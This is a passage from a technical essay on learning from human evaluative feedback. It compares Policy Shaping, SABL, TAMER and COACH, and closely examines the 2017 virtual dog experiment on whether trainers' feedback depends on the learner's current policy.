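*Policy Shaping* combines this with what the learner finds out by trial and error, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose the robot's own experience gives the left route a 30 per cent chance of being best and the right route 70 per cent, while the trainer's feedback gives 80 and 20. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the combined probabilities are 63 and 37 per cent. The formula above leaves out the trainer's silence. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which pairs Policy Shaping with a method called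 Bayesian Q-learning, cites work by Cederborg and colleagues (2015) on how Policy Shaping should interpret it.

The algorithm uses the same C for every response, which assumes that feedback is fixed. It gives an approval the same weight whatever the robot was doing at the time, and it multiplies the odds as if each response were an independent judgement of whether the action is right.

Griffith and colleagues report that Advise is robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback. This is plausible if the errors are random. If a trainer labels a bad action 20 times and mislabels it one time in five, the action will get about four approvals and 16 disapprovals, so it will still look very bad. But when the policy causes the inconsistency, the errors come in runs, and a long run in one direction can outweigh the rest of the feedback.

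The trainer in the hall has spent the morning watching the robot drive through the water. When it starts turning left, she approves four times, which puts the odds for the left turn at 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. Later the robot discovers the short route on the right, and she comes to expect it. She now disapproves when the robot turns left, and after four disapprovals Δ is 0. The probability is back to 50 per cent, as if she had given no feedback on the left turn, even though she wanted the robot to end up going right all along. If she had judged every left turn against the short route, Δ would have been −8 and the probability about one in 65,000.

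The lost information does not always lead to a wrong choice. If the trainer has approved the right turn at least once more than she has disapproved it, the robot will rate it at 80 per cent or higher and prefer it to the left. The more serious problem arises earlier, just after the robot has found the short route. One approval of the right turn gives it 80 per cent, against 99.6 for the left, so the feedback still favours the long way round. Each approval she gave the robot's first improvement takes one disapproval to cancel, so the more she encouraged it, the more disapprovals she must give.

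Adjusting C does not help much. Half the labels for the left turn are approvals and half are disapprovals, so the value of C that fits them best is 0.5. At that value the formula gives 50 per cent regardless of the count, so the trainer's feedback has no effect on the robot.

A designer could give older labels less weight. If each label counts for 0.8 times as much as the next one, four approvals followed by four disapprovals give a Δ of about −1.7, and with C at 0.8 the probability falls to about 8 per cent. But the robot also gradually forgets feedback from trainers whose standards never change, including feedback on situations it rarely meets.

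"Policy shaping" is also the name of a training strategy in which a trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the strategy and the algorithm are unrelated. When a trainer follows the strategy, the praise and later punishment of an action cancel out in the algorithm's counts.

Later versions of Policy Shaping also assume that feedback is fixed. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the separate counts with a neural network so that the learner can generalise to situations where it has received no feedback. The network still treats each approval or disapproval as a noisy sign of whether the action is optimal. In simulation, the system matched or outperformed the comparison methods on average. But if a trainer approved the left turn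 only because the robot had been doing worse, the network will generalise that approval to new states too.

### SABL works out what silence means

Robert Loftin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues, developed SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). Like Policy Shaping, it treats each response as evidence about which policy the trainer wants. Its parameters for how often she gives explicit praise and blame let it treat silence as evidence too, and it can learn these parameters from her feedback.

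For example, a trainer might praise 20 per cent of right moves, blame 80 per cent of wrong ones, and otherwise stay silent. She is then silent after 80 per cent of right moves and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so silence is four times as likely after a right move. If the robot had thought a move equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence would make it 80 per cent sure that the move was right. If the trainer instead praised 80 per cent of right moves and blamed 20 per cent of wrong ones, the same silence would make the robot 80 per cent sure that the move was wrong.

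The independence assumption here is that those habits are fixed. The model allows them to differ between trainers, but not to change for one trainer as the robot improves. The trainer in the previous section who stopped clicking because the robot had understood her would violate this assumption.

Suppose a trainer starts by praising 80 per cent of right moves and blaming 40 per cent of wrong ones. Silence then follows 20 per cent of right moves and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so SABL learns to divide the odds that a move is right by three after each silence. By the time the robot is 96.4 per cent sure of the right turn, at odds of 27 to 1, the trainer is satisfied and has stopped praising it. SABL still treats her silence as evidence against the turn, so three silences cut the odds to 9 to 1, then 3 to 1, then evens.

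If she now praises only 10 per cent of right moves and still blames 40 per cent of wrong ones, her silence has become evidence that a move was right, because it follows 90 per cent of right moves and 60 per cent of wrong ones. A version of SABL that estimated her habits from recent feedback alone could eventually detect this. One that averaged equal amounts of early and late feedback would estimate that she praises 45 per cent of right moves, and would treat her silence as almost uninformative.

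SABL can therefore learn more from a trainer with steady habits than TAMER or the basic version of Policy Shaping, which learn nothing from silence. But SABL is also more vulnerable to changes in her habits, because a change that would not affect the other two can reverse its conclusions.

### Can TAMER keep up with a moving target?

In 2008, Knox and Stone wrote that people's standards rise as the agent improves, so the trainer's reward function changes over time. They concluded that the learner should update a little with each response and give more weight to recent feedback. A year later, they wrote more cautiously that intuition and some evidence supported the claim, but that they had not tested it. So although H does not take the policy as an input, they expected H to change and meant TAMER's model to follow it.

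*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) adds that trainers usually have a range of acceptable policies in mind, not just one. The range may shrink if the agent does better than expected, or grow if the trainer gets bored. Strictly speaking, a change in this range is a change in the target behaviour, which the independence assumption allows. But a TAMER agent cannot distinguish it from a change in the baseline, and has to replace its old predictions in either case.

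The agent does not need to predict the trainer's numbers exactly. It chooses correctly as long as its predictions put the actions in the right order. This helps a great deal if the trainer judges by advantage, because a change in the baseline raises or lowers every action in a state by the same amount. In the hall, going straight was worth −4, turning left 2 and turning right 5, which gives these advantages:

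| What the robot usually does | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight nine times in ten, otherwise left | −0.6 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise left | −8.7 | −2.7 | 0.3 |

The numbers fall by 8.1 from the first row to the second, but the order and the gaps stay the same. A robot with all its predictions from one row would choose the right turn. It goes wrong when it compares predictions from different rows. If its prediction for the left turn dates from the morning, and its prediction for the right turn is up to date, the difference between them is

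[5 − V(now)] − [2 − V(then)] = 3 − [V(now) − V(then)]

The right turn ranks above the left turn only while the baseline has risen by less than 3 since the trainer last responded to a left turn. One test of whether tracking is fast enough is therefore whether the robot gets new feedback on competing actions before the trainer's baseline moves by more than the gap between those actions.

In this example the baseline has risen by 8.1, so the robot will make mistakes, but it can recover. Suppose that in the morning it learned to predict 5.4 for the left turn and 8.4 for the right, and that its step size is 0.6. The trainer, now used to the right turn, gives it 0.3. The prediction for the right turn drops to 3.5, below that for the left, so the robot goes left. She responds with −2.7, which lowers the left turn's prediction to 0.5, and the robot goes back to turning right. After three more right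 turns, the prediction for the right has fallen slightly below that for the left, and the robot tries the left once more. She gives −2.7 again, and from then on the robot turns right, having made two wrong trips in all.

With a step size of 0.1 it would take ten, spread over a longer period. But a large step size makes the model follow the trainer's mistakes as well as real changes in her standards. If her responses scatter randomly around a steady value, the prediction scatters by about 65 per cent as much with a step size of 0.6, and by about 23 per cent as much with 0.1. Shrinking the step size over time would make predictions more accurate for a trainer who never changed, but the model would become less and less able to follow one who did. Knox and Stone kept the step size constant, and suspected that this was one reason the Tetris agent stopped improving so early.

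Two wrong trips across a hall do little harm, but tracking is a poor defence where a mistake could hurt someone, or where the robot meets a situation so rarely that the trainer's expectations change a lot between visits. Tracking also requires the trainer to keep giving feedback. If she stops because she is satisfied, the predictions stay as they are, and nobody corrects them if they are in the wrong order.

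The robot can also get stuck before it discovers the best action. Knox and Stone found that their agents explored enough even though they always took the action with the highest predicted feedback, because a good trainer would punish an unwanted action until another action had a higher prediction. But suppose the robot has learned to turn left and has never tried turning right. Once it turns left every time, the baseline equals the value of turning left, so the advantage of turning left is 0. A trainer who judged only by advantage would give no feedback, TAMER would make no update, and the robot would take the long route indefinitely. Occasional random actions would solve this problem, provided the trainer praised turning right when it came up. A trainer who compared the left turn with her target would instead give it −3, and two such responses would make the robot try something else.

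In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) say that it is not known precisely how TAMER responds to feedback based on advantage. They argue that if TAMER can learn the advantage function as it changes with the policy, choosing the action with the highest predicted feedback should be optimal, because the action with the greatest advantage is always the best one in that state.

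That is true in the hall, where the robot always finishes a route it has started, but not in general, because the advantage of an action depends on what the robot will do afterwards. If turning right led to a doorway that the robot kept bumping into, an accurate trainer would rate the turn lower until the robot had learned to get through. Choosing the action with the greatest advantage improves on the current policy, but the robot may have to repeat this many times, with fresh feedback each time, to reach the best policy. A TAMER agent that tracked its trainer's feedback perfectly would still need her to stay and reassess the right turn once it could get through the doorway.

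## The 2017 virtual dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the independence assumption using a virtual dog whose every move they had scripted. They recruited trainers for the dog through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Three dogs and a slider

The trainers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without walking on any green ones. Guan Wang, one of the experimenters, describes the layout in his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (2020). The grid had two rows of five cells, with the yellow goal in the bottom right corner. The dog started in the bottom row, one cell from the left, with the two green cells between it and the goal.

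The dog could behave in three ways, and the layout gives the length of each route:

| Dog | Route | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Right, straight through the green cells | 3 |
| Alright | Left, up, along the top row and down | 7 |
| Good | Up, along the top row and down | 5 |

The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The trainer then watched the dog walk from the start to the goal three times and responded to every step with a slider. The slider started each time in the middle, at "Do Nothing", which counted as 0. Positions on one side stood for praise and treats, up to 50, and those on the other for scolding and a mild electric shock, down to −50.

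None of this feedback affected the dog. In its first two episodes it behaved as the researchers had said it would, and in the third it always took the "alright" route. One group of trainers therefore saw a bad dog get better (the improving condition), another saw an alright dog stay the same (steady), and the third saw a good dog get worse (degrading). Wang says the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

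### Why the first step of the last episode matters

At the start of the third episode, every trainer saw the dog take the same step left from the same cell, and had the same instructions about where it should go. If their feedback did not depend on the dog's policy, the three groups should have given about the same range of responses.

The first step is a stronger test than later steps would have been because the trainer's expectations still come from the earlier episodes. By the second step, a trainer in the degrading condition has already seen the dog acting differently and may have lowered her expectations. Trainers responded to every step, so less frequent feedback could not explain the result.

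The groups had seen different policies before the third episode, but in that episode the dog followed the same script for everyone and was certain to go left. Its true advantage for going left was therefore zero in all three groups, and trainers who knew the script would have had no reason to respond differently from one group to another. So the experiment tests whether feedback depends on the trainer's estimate of the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues describe their result in terms of the trainer's "perception of the learner's behavior", but leave open how people form that perception and how far it differs from the real policy.

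### The results

These are the responses to that first step:

| Condition | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, one-sided, p < 0.05 |
| Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, two-sided, p < 0.01 |
| Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, one-sided, p < 0.05 |

The last column reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the responses by size to test whether they lean to one side of zero. There was also a significant difference among the three groups (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, the improving condition differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the steady and degrading conditions did not differ significantly.

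For an identical step, the average response was 28 points higher on a 100-point scale in the improving condition than in the steady condition. This difference is more than one standard deviation and is good evidence that feedback is not independent of the policy.

The evidence that the sign changed is a little weaker. A Z of 1.71 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test and about 0.09 in a two-sided test. The researchers had planned the one-sided test because they expected praise in the improving condition, so the choice is defensible, but the result is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The independence assumption would fail even if trainers in that condition had only punished the dog less, but a change of sign matters for an algorithm such as Policy Shaping, which uses only the sign of the feedback.

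Trainers in the improving condition also seem to have disagreed with one another. The median rating of 24 is about halfway from neutral to the strongest praise, but the mean is only 9.8, so some trainers must have rated the step much lower. They may have done so because a step to the left takes the dog away from the goal, and looks like progress only to someone who realises that the dog is going round the grass.

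It is unclear how many of them could have known that. According to the published paper, the researchers showed participants "examples of each behavior" before training, but Wang writes that people watched only the behaviour their own dog had learned. If Wang is right, nobody in the improving condition had seen a dog set off to the left before, so they had to guess where it was going.

The paper, its preprint and Wang's thesis don't report how many people took part. A signed-rank Z of −3.15 requires at least about 13 nonzero responses, even if all of them are negative. Together with the means and standard deviations, this suggests perhaps 15 to 25 people in each condition, though that estimate assumes normally distributed data, which these evidently were not.

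The result also rests on one slider reading per person, and people are not very consistent with such scales. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), 90 online participants judged a robot reaching for and pressing a button. Even on this simple task, their feedback could be inconsistent, whether they gave a number or just said good or bad. With random assignment, this noise should affect all three groups alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

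### Do the responses follow the advantage?

MacGlashan and colleagues went on to treat feedback as an advantage, but the experiment supports that step less well than it supports the general claim that feedback depends on the policy.

Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each step and another 5 for each green cell. The bad route is then worth −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5. If a trainer expects the dog to do what it did before, and recognises the alright route from its first step, the advantages are:

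Improving: −7 − (−13) = 6

Steady: −7 − (−7) = 0

Degrading: −7 − (−5) = −2

The exact sizes depend on the invented points, but the order stays the same as long as walking on the grass is worse than taking the long way round. The improving dog should get praise, the steady dog nothing and the degrading dog punishment. But on average, the steady dog got the most punishment and the degrading dog somewhat less.

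The order of those two results is not much of a problem for the advantage model, because they did not differ significantly. With 20 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of several points in the other direction. The steady dog's −18.3 is harder to explain, because a trainer who judged purely by the dog's usual behaviour would have left the slider at about zero.

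The model can explain why people punished the steady dog if these trainers expected it to have learned something by the third episode. But it still can't explain why they would punish it more than the degrading dog, if they really did. If a trainer thought the steady dog was as likely to take the good route as the alright one, her baseline would be −6 and the advantage of the left step would be −1. Even if she was sure that it would take the good route, the advantage would fall only to −2, the same as in the degrading condition.

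The improving condition also poses a difficulty, because an advantage depends on what the learner does next. A dog that steps left and then returns to its old habits will walk back through the grass and lose 15 points over the whole trip, 2 more than if it had gone straight there. On that reading, even the trainer of a bad dog should punish the left step. She gets to +6 only if she takes the step as a sign that the policy has changed while still using the old policy as her baseline. This departs slightly from the textbook definition of advantage, though it is a natural way to think about a dog that is learning.

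A simpler rule fits the averages at least as well. Under this rule, trainers penalise the dog for leaving the best route but give it credit for doing better than before. The steady and degrading dogs would both get the full penalty, while the improving dog would get a smaller penalty or even praise. Feedback would still depend on the policy, but only when behaviour improved. It is easy to invent rules like this when there are only three averages to explain, and the experiment cannot show which one is right.

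### What else could have changed the feedback

The researchers told the trainers how good their dog was and then showed them. A person who hears that her dog is "bad" may decide to be lenient before it has taken a step. Her feedback would still be policy-dependent, since the label describes the policy, but this effect would matter much less for robots. Robot trainers usually aren't told how good the robot has become, so their expectations will change only if they notice the change by watching. Psychologists have separated these two sources of information when studying how people rate each other's work. In *The Influence of Indirect Knowledge of Previous Performance*, Reilly et al. (1998) had some people read favourable information about a worker's past performance before they watched and rated a video, while others read nothing. A new dog experiment could likewise give some trainers only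 the label and others only the two episodes.

The trainers may also have been responding to whether the dog appeared to listen. A trainer who disliked the step to the left had probably already punished the steady dog for it twice when the dog did it again. Wang suggests that a trainer may grow disappointed with a learner that shows no improvement and begin to punish behaviour she once accepted. In the improving condition, the dog seemed to have finally responded to the feedback. If feedback is a message, as *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* concluded, then praise at that point might mean "yes, keep changing" and have little to do with how good the left step was. The degrading dog had given its trainer no reason to think it stubborn, which could explain why it received slightly less harsh feedback than the steady one.

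The experimenters could test this by showing trainers the first two episodes as recordings from before they took charge, with no slider. The dog would have the same history, but it would not have ignored any of their feedback. If trainers then stopped punishing the steady dog, the −18.3 probably came from frustration.

That change would remove another difference between the groups. Because the routes had different lengths, trainers had already used the slider 6 times in the improving condition, 10 in the degrading condition and 14 in the steady condition when they reached the critical step. Average feedback decreases in the same order. The eight extra clicks could have made people a little more impatient, though probably not enough to turn praise into punishment.

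People may instead judge a performance by contrast with what they have just seen, whoever did it. Kevin Eva, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, describes such an experiment in UBC's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012). Medical educators watched either good or poor performances and then graded borderline ones. Those who had just seen poor performances gave grades 30 to 100 per cent higher than those who had seen good ones, depending on the patient case. Examiners normally see one candidate after another, so this contrast does not require knowing how a particular person usually behaves.

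The pattern of results in these studies also looks rather like that of the dog experiment. In *Context effects in performance appraisals*, Bravo and Kravitz (1996) asked 207 students to evaluate three instructors from scripts, with the first two setting the context for the third. When the third instructor was average, ratings moved away from the context, and a bad context had a larger effect than a good one. Similarly, two bad episodes in the dog experiment seem to have raised the feedback on an alright one a lot, while two good episodes did not lower it compared with the steady condition. *A Theory of Contrast Effects in Performance Appraisal and Social Cognitive Judgments* (2014) proposes that contrast is most likely when, among other things, the target is average and the context is both negative and uniform. An alright dog after two identical bad episodes meets all three conditions.

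Timing may also matter. In one study in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), 71 people watched a series of videotapes and rated the third from memory a day later. Contrast was weak and not statistically significant, although an earlier study with the same tapes had found it. The dog's trainers responded straight after each step, so no such delay would have weakened the effect of contrast on their feedback.

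If contrast is the explanation, the learner's policy matters only because the trainer has usually been watching it. Someone supervising two robots might praise one for a mediocre move because the other has just crashed, and an algorithm that used only the first robot's policy could not correct for that. Replacing the dog before the last episode would test this explanation. If trainers who have watched a bad dog are just as generous to a new dog, they are not comparing the new dog with its own past behavior.

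Another possible explanation is that trainers of bad dogs may have privately settled for any route that avoided the grass, even though the instructions set the same target for everybody. This would technically be consistent with the independence assumption, which allows feedback to change with the target. Asking trainers afterwards to draw the route they wanted would show whether this had happened.

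### A larger experiment

Every group in the dog experiment had seen earlier episodes, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to the left step with no history. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, made a related criticism of research on ratings at work. They thought its usual design was too flawed to give clear answers. In their own study, 123 students rated an average lecture after rating two good lectures, two poor ones or none. A group of dog trainers with no earlier episodes would show whether a bad history raises feedback, a good or unchanging one lowers it, or both.

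The experiment also tested only one action. Each of the three routes begins with a different step, so the last episode could be bad, alright or good, in combination with each kind of history. With the same invented points as before, the advantage model predicts:

| First two episodes | Last episode bad | Last episode alright | Last episode good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Alright | −6 | 0 | 2 |
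| Good | −8 | −2 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues' data cover only the middle column. The full table would test the advantage model much more strictly, because a change in history should move all three responses in a row by the same amount. Under the contrast theory, history should affect the middle column more than the other two if contrast is strongest for average targets. If trainers judged only by the target, all the rows would be the same.

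Another version could vary how often the dog takes each route. A dog that had taken the good route in half of its earlier episodes and the bad route in the rest would have a baseline of −9, so the alright route should earn mild praise. But a trainer who compared the dog only with its most recent episode would praise it warmly if it had just taken the bad route and punish it if it had just taken the good one. *Relatively speaking* (2015) studied this question in examiners, randomly dividing 61 clinicians into three groups to compare the influence of the performance just before with that of a longer series.

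Nobody appears to have published a replication of the dog experiment or a version with these controls, and later papers have tended to draw more from it than it measured. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* cites the 2017 paper when describing diminishing returns, the tendency to praise a good action less as the learner adopts it. The experiment could not have shown this, because none of the dogs behaved well in the last episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* credits the paper with showing that trainers tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence "rather than absolute performance". That fits the improving condition, but trainers punished the steady dog for performing at its usual level, as people would if they were judging its absolute performance.

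## COACH, a learning rule that treats feedback as advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each response from the trainer once, to make recent actions more or less likely, and then discards it. TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL instead store some summary of old feedback, which can go out of date when the trainer's expectations change. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for trainers who judge by advantage. In its basic form it also works, on average, for trainers who judge from the wrong baseline, provided they get the differences between actions right.

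### How advantages change as the learner improves

Suppose a learner behaves perfectly everywhere except in one state, where it can choose between three actions with Q-values of 0, 4 and 10. Its behaviour elsewhere isn't changing, so these values stay fixed. If it takes the worst action nine times in ten and each of the others one time in twenty, the baseline is

V = 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7

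and the middle action has an advantage of 4 − 0.7 = 3.3. Once the learner takes the best action nine times in ten, V is 9.2 and the advantage of the middle action is −5.2. The table adds a stage in between:

| What the learner usually does | V | Worst action (Q = 0) | Middle action (Q = 4) | Best action (Q = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action, 90% | 0.7 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Middle action, 90% | 4.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
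| Best action, 90% | 9.2 | −9.2 | −5.2 | 0.8 |

In their preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues use a three-action case like this one to argue that advantages reproduce three habits that animal trainers learn. The first is to reduce praise as the animal adopts the behaviour. Praise for the best action falls from 9.3 to 5.9 to 0.8, and would reach zero if the learner always took it. A trainer who does this can gradually stop praising without having to signal that training is over.

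Animal trainers also learn to praise in proportion to the improvement. While the learner mostly takes the worst of three actions, the best action receives nearly three times as much praise as the middle one, so the learner's behavior changes fastest where it can improve most.

The third habit is to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later. If the middle action's probability stays at 5 per cent, V is 0.2 plus ten times the probability of the best action, so the trainer switches from praise to punishment once the learner takes the best action more than 38 per cent of the time. The preprint recommends this habit because it always gives the learner a direction to improve in, even when there are too many possible policies to search.

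Experts recommend these habits, but untrained people may not have them. A trainer who gave exact advantages would also have to balance praise and blame. The advantages in each row of the table average zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action, because V is the average of the Q-values. The people who taught Sophie to bake probably did not balance the two, since most of them gave more praise than blame from the start.

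### From the policy gradient to the update

COACH adapts a family of reinforcement learners called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V and uses the estimate to comment on each step. If an action brings an immediate reward r and leads to a state s′, the critic's comment is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For example, if there is no discounting and the best action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 9, the comment is 1 + 9 − 0.7 = 9.3, the same as the action's advantage in the first row. When outcomes are uncertain the comment varies from one try to the next, but it equals the advantage on average as long as the estimate of V is accurate.

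MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people's praise and blame also follow the advantage, a person can replace the critic. Arumugam and colleagues restated the premise as "human feedback can be treated as an unbiased estimate of the advantage function", where unbiased means correct on average.

The actor learns by adjusting its parameters, θ, which are the numbers that determine its action probabilities. Write ρ for the total discounted reward it can expect from the start of an episode. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved, gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest:

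∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) × Q(s,a)

Here ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, so ∇π(a | s) is how much the probability of action a changes with a small change in each parameter. The theorem sums these slopes over all actions, giving more weight to more valuable actions, and then over all states, weighted by d(s). In this formula, d(s) is a discounted version of the state distribution, in which a visit at step t of an episode counts for γ^t.

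A learner can't compute the sum directly, because it would need to know the value of every action in every state. At any moment it has one state, one action and one response. Multiplying and dividing by π(a | s) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions that the learner takes:

Σ_a π(a | s) × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × Q(s,a)

A learner that follows its policy already takes each action with probability π(a | s), so it can leave out the first factor. Putting the trainer's response f in place of Q gives the COACH update:

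change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The slopes give the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. The sign of f determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and the magnitude of f and the learning rate α scale the step.

Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the learner takes each action. In 100 visits to the state, the learner in the first row takes the worst action about 90 times and the best about five times. Without the division, the worst action would have 18 times as much influence as the best. Dividing by 0.9 multiplies each update for the worst action by 1.11, and dividing by 0.05 multiplies each update for the best action by 20, so both actions end up with a total weight of about 100.

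These multipliers are large for rare actions, but the slopes can shrink along with the probabilities. MacGlashan and colleagues used a softmax policy, which gives each action a preference and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that preference. If every action has its own preference in every state, the slope divided by the probability is 1 − π(a | s) for the action taken and −π(b | s) for any other action b, so it never exceeds 1 in size. With a learning rate of 0.1, a response of 9.3 to the best action in the first row raises its probability from 5 per cent to about 22.

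The sign of f alone determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. A mild "good" after several enthusiastic ones still makes the action more likely, so COACH avoids the fault that made a TAMER robot drive away from the pink ball after its trainer mildly rewarded it for staying there. When the trainer is silent, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Why a wrong baseline cancels

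MacGlashan and colleagues give the condition on feedback as an average response of Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that does not depend on the action. Setting v(s) to zero gives Q, and setting it to V(s) gives the advantage. To see why the choice makes no difference on average, take the part of the average update that comes from v(s) alone (leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate):

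Σ_a π(a | s) × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × v(s)

= v(s) × Σ_a ∇π(a | s)

= v(s) × ∇[Σ_a π(a | s)]

= v(s) × ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The proof depends on dividing by the action's probability. Without this division, giving every action the same praise would push the learner to choose its most frequent action even more often.

Consider a trainer who got used to the learner when it mostly took the worst action, and has not noticed that it now mostly takes the best. She still judges against a baseline of 0.7 when V has risen to 9.2, so each of her responses is 8.5 too high:

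| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response with the right baseline | −9.2 | −5.2 | 0.8 |
| Response with the old baseline | −0.7 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Average change in preference, with either baseline | −0.46 | −0.26 | 0.72 |

For a softmax policy, the average change in an action's preference is the learning rate times the action's probability times the amount by which its response exceeds the average response. The old baseline raises every response by 8.5, which also raises the average from 0 to 8.5, so the result is the same as with the right baseline. The out-of-date trainer makes the middle action more likely each time she praises it, but she praises the best action more strongly and more often, so the middle action becomes less likely on average. A trainer who is too generous with every action by the same amount also does no harm on average, which is reassuring because people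 were generous with Sophie.

The proof requires her to be too generous by the same amount for every action, which she can't do with only a plus and a minus button. Judging from the old baseline, she presses minus for the worst action and plus for the other two, so her feedback no longer distinguishes the middle action from the best. The preference for the middle action then rises by 0.005 on average, whereas a trainer with the right baseline would have lowered it by 0.09. Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH could have this problem because it records each response as −1, 0 or 1.

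A trainer who misjudges the differences between actions harms learning even if her baseline is perfect. If she believes the middle action is worth 12 instead of 4, the learner will come to prefer it to the best action. If she believes it is worth 8, the learner will still come to prefer the best action in this state, though perhaps more slowly. But a robot usually shares parameters between states, so an exaggerated small gain in one state can outweigh a larger gain in another.

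Random silence only slows learning. If a trainer misses half of the learner's actions, regardless of which actions they are, the average response halves and the learner needs twice as long. Selective silence can also shift the learner's preferences in the wrong direction. Suppose the trainer with the old baseline stops commenting on the best action because it has become routine, but still responds to the others with −0.7 and 3.3. On average, the preference for the middle action then rises by 0.16 and the preference for the best action falls by 0.12, even though the trainer still thinks the best action is better.

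If the trainer had judged actions against the current baseline, she could have stopped giving feedback on the best action almost safely, because its advantage is only 0.8 and she would have given the other two actions strongly negative feedback. So tapering works with COACH when the trainer gives less feedback because her baseline has risen, but it causes trouble when she does so out of boredom and still praises other actions she happens to notice.

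An error that cancels on average can still do harm in a single training session. For example, a robot might start out equally likely to take any of the three actions, with a trainer who scores them against a baseline of −10 and so gives them 10, 14 and 20. If the robot happens to try the worst action first, that action's probability rises from 33 to 58 per cent with a learning rate of 0.1. An accurate trainer would have given it −4.7, cutting its probability to 24 per cent. These accidents would even out over many robots, but the trainer may have only one, and it will now try the better actions less often.

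Baselines do more than reduce noise, which is the usual explanation of why they help. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise and the shape of the objective do not fully determine how such learners progress. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) goes further for the natural policy gradient, a relative of the rule above that rescales each update. It shows that the variance of these updates is unbounded with or without a baseline, and that using V as the baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. COACH uses the ordinary gradient, so the proof does not apply to it directly. Still, the learner that jumped to 58 per cent on its first try did so because of an aggressive update, which a better baseline would have prevented.

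### Real-time COACH

The update described so far assumes that the trainer responds to each action immediately. For robots that act many times a second, MacGlashan and colleagues added a fixed delay, a way to sum responses, and a memory of recent actions.

The system assigns each response to what the robot was doing d steps earlier, where d is the delay. For this robot, d was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. As in the pink ball test, the system adds up quick presses into one stronger response.

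The memory is an eligibility trace, e, a running total of the slopes for past actions. At each step the system shrinks the old total and adds the newest term, and any feedback then changes the parameters in the direction of the whole trace:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

In the first line, s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the memory fades. An action k steps further back gets λ^k times as much credit, so when λ is 0, only the action from d steps ago gets credit.

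The robot kept two traces, and the trainer's choice of button determined which one it used. Responses of +1 and −1 used a λ of 0.95, which halves an action's credit in about 14 steps, or just under half a second. A response of +4 used a λ of 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve the credit, so one press could reward everything the robot had done in the last minute almost equally.

The short trace also makes up for slow reactions. The 0.198-second delay is at the fast end of human reaction times. If someone takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the action she was judging happened about 18 steps before the one the system picks out, and it gets 40 per cent as much credit as that one. The actions in between get more, though she may have had no opinion of them.

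Shah and colleagues show that a trace adds no bias when the feedback is the exact advantage. The learner chooses its later actions from its own policy, whatever it did earlier, and under that policy advantages average zero in every state. The later feedback that the trace attributes to an earlier action therefore also averages zero, although it adds noise.

But the cancellation fails if the trainer's baseline is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot in the hall can take a left route of 8 metres or a right route of 5. The trainer responds once per metre and is 2 points too generous each time, and the trace doesn't fade. The left route then gets 16 extra points and the right route 10. The right turn is actually worth 3 points more than the left, but the learner will treat it as worth 3 points less. This is a mild form of the positive reward cycle, since the robot gains by giving its trainer more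 chances to be generous. If the trace faded with a λ of 0.8, the right turn would stay ahead by 1.4 points.

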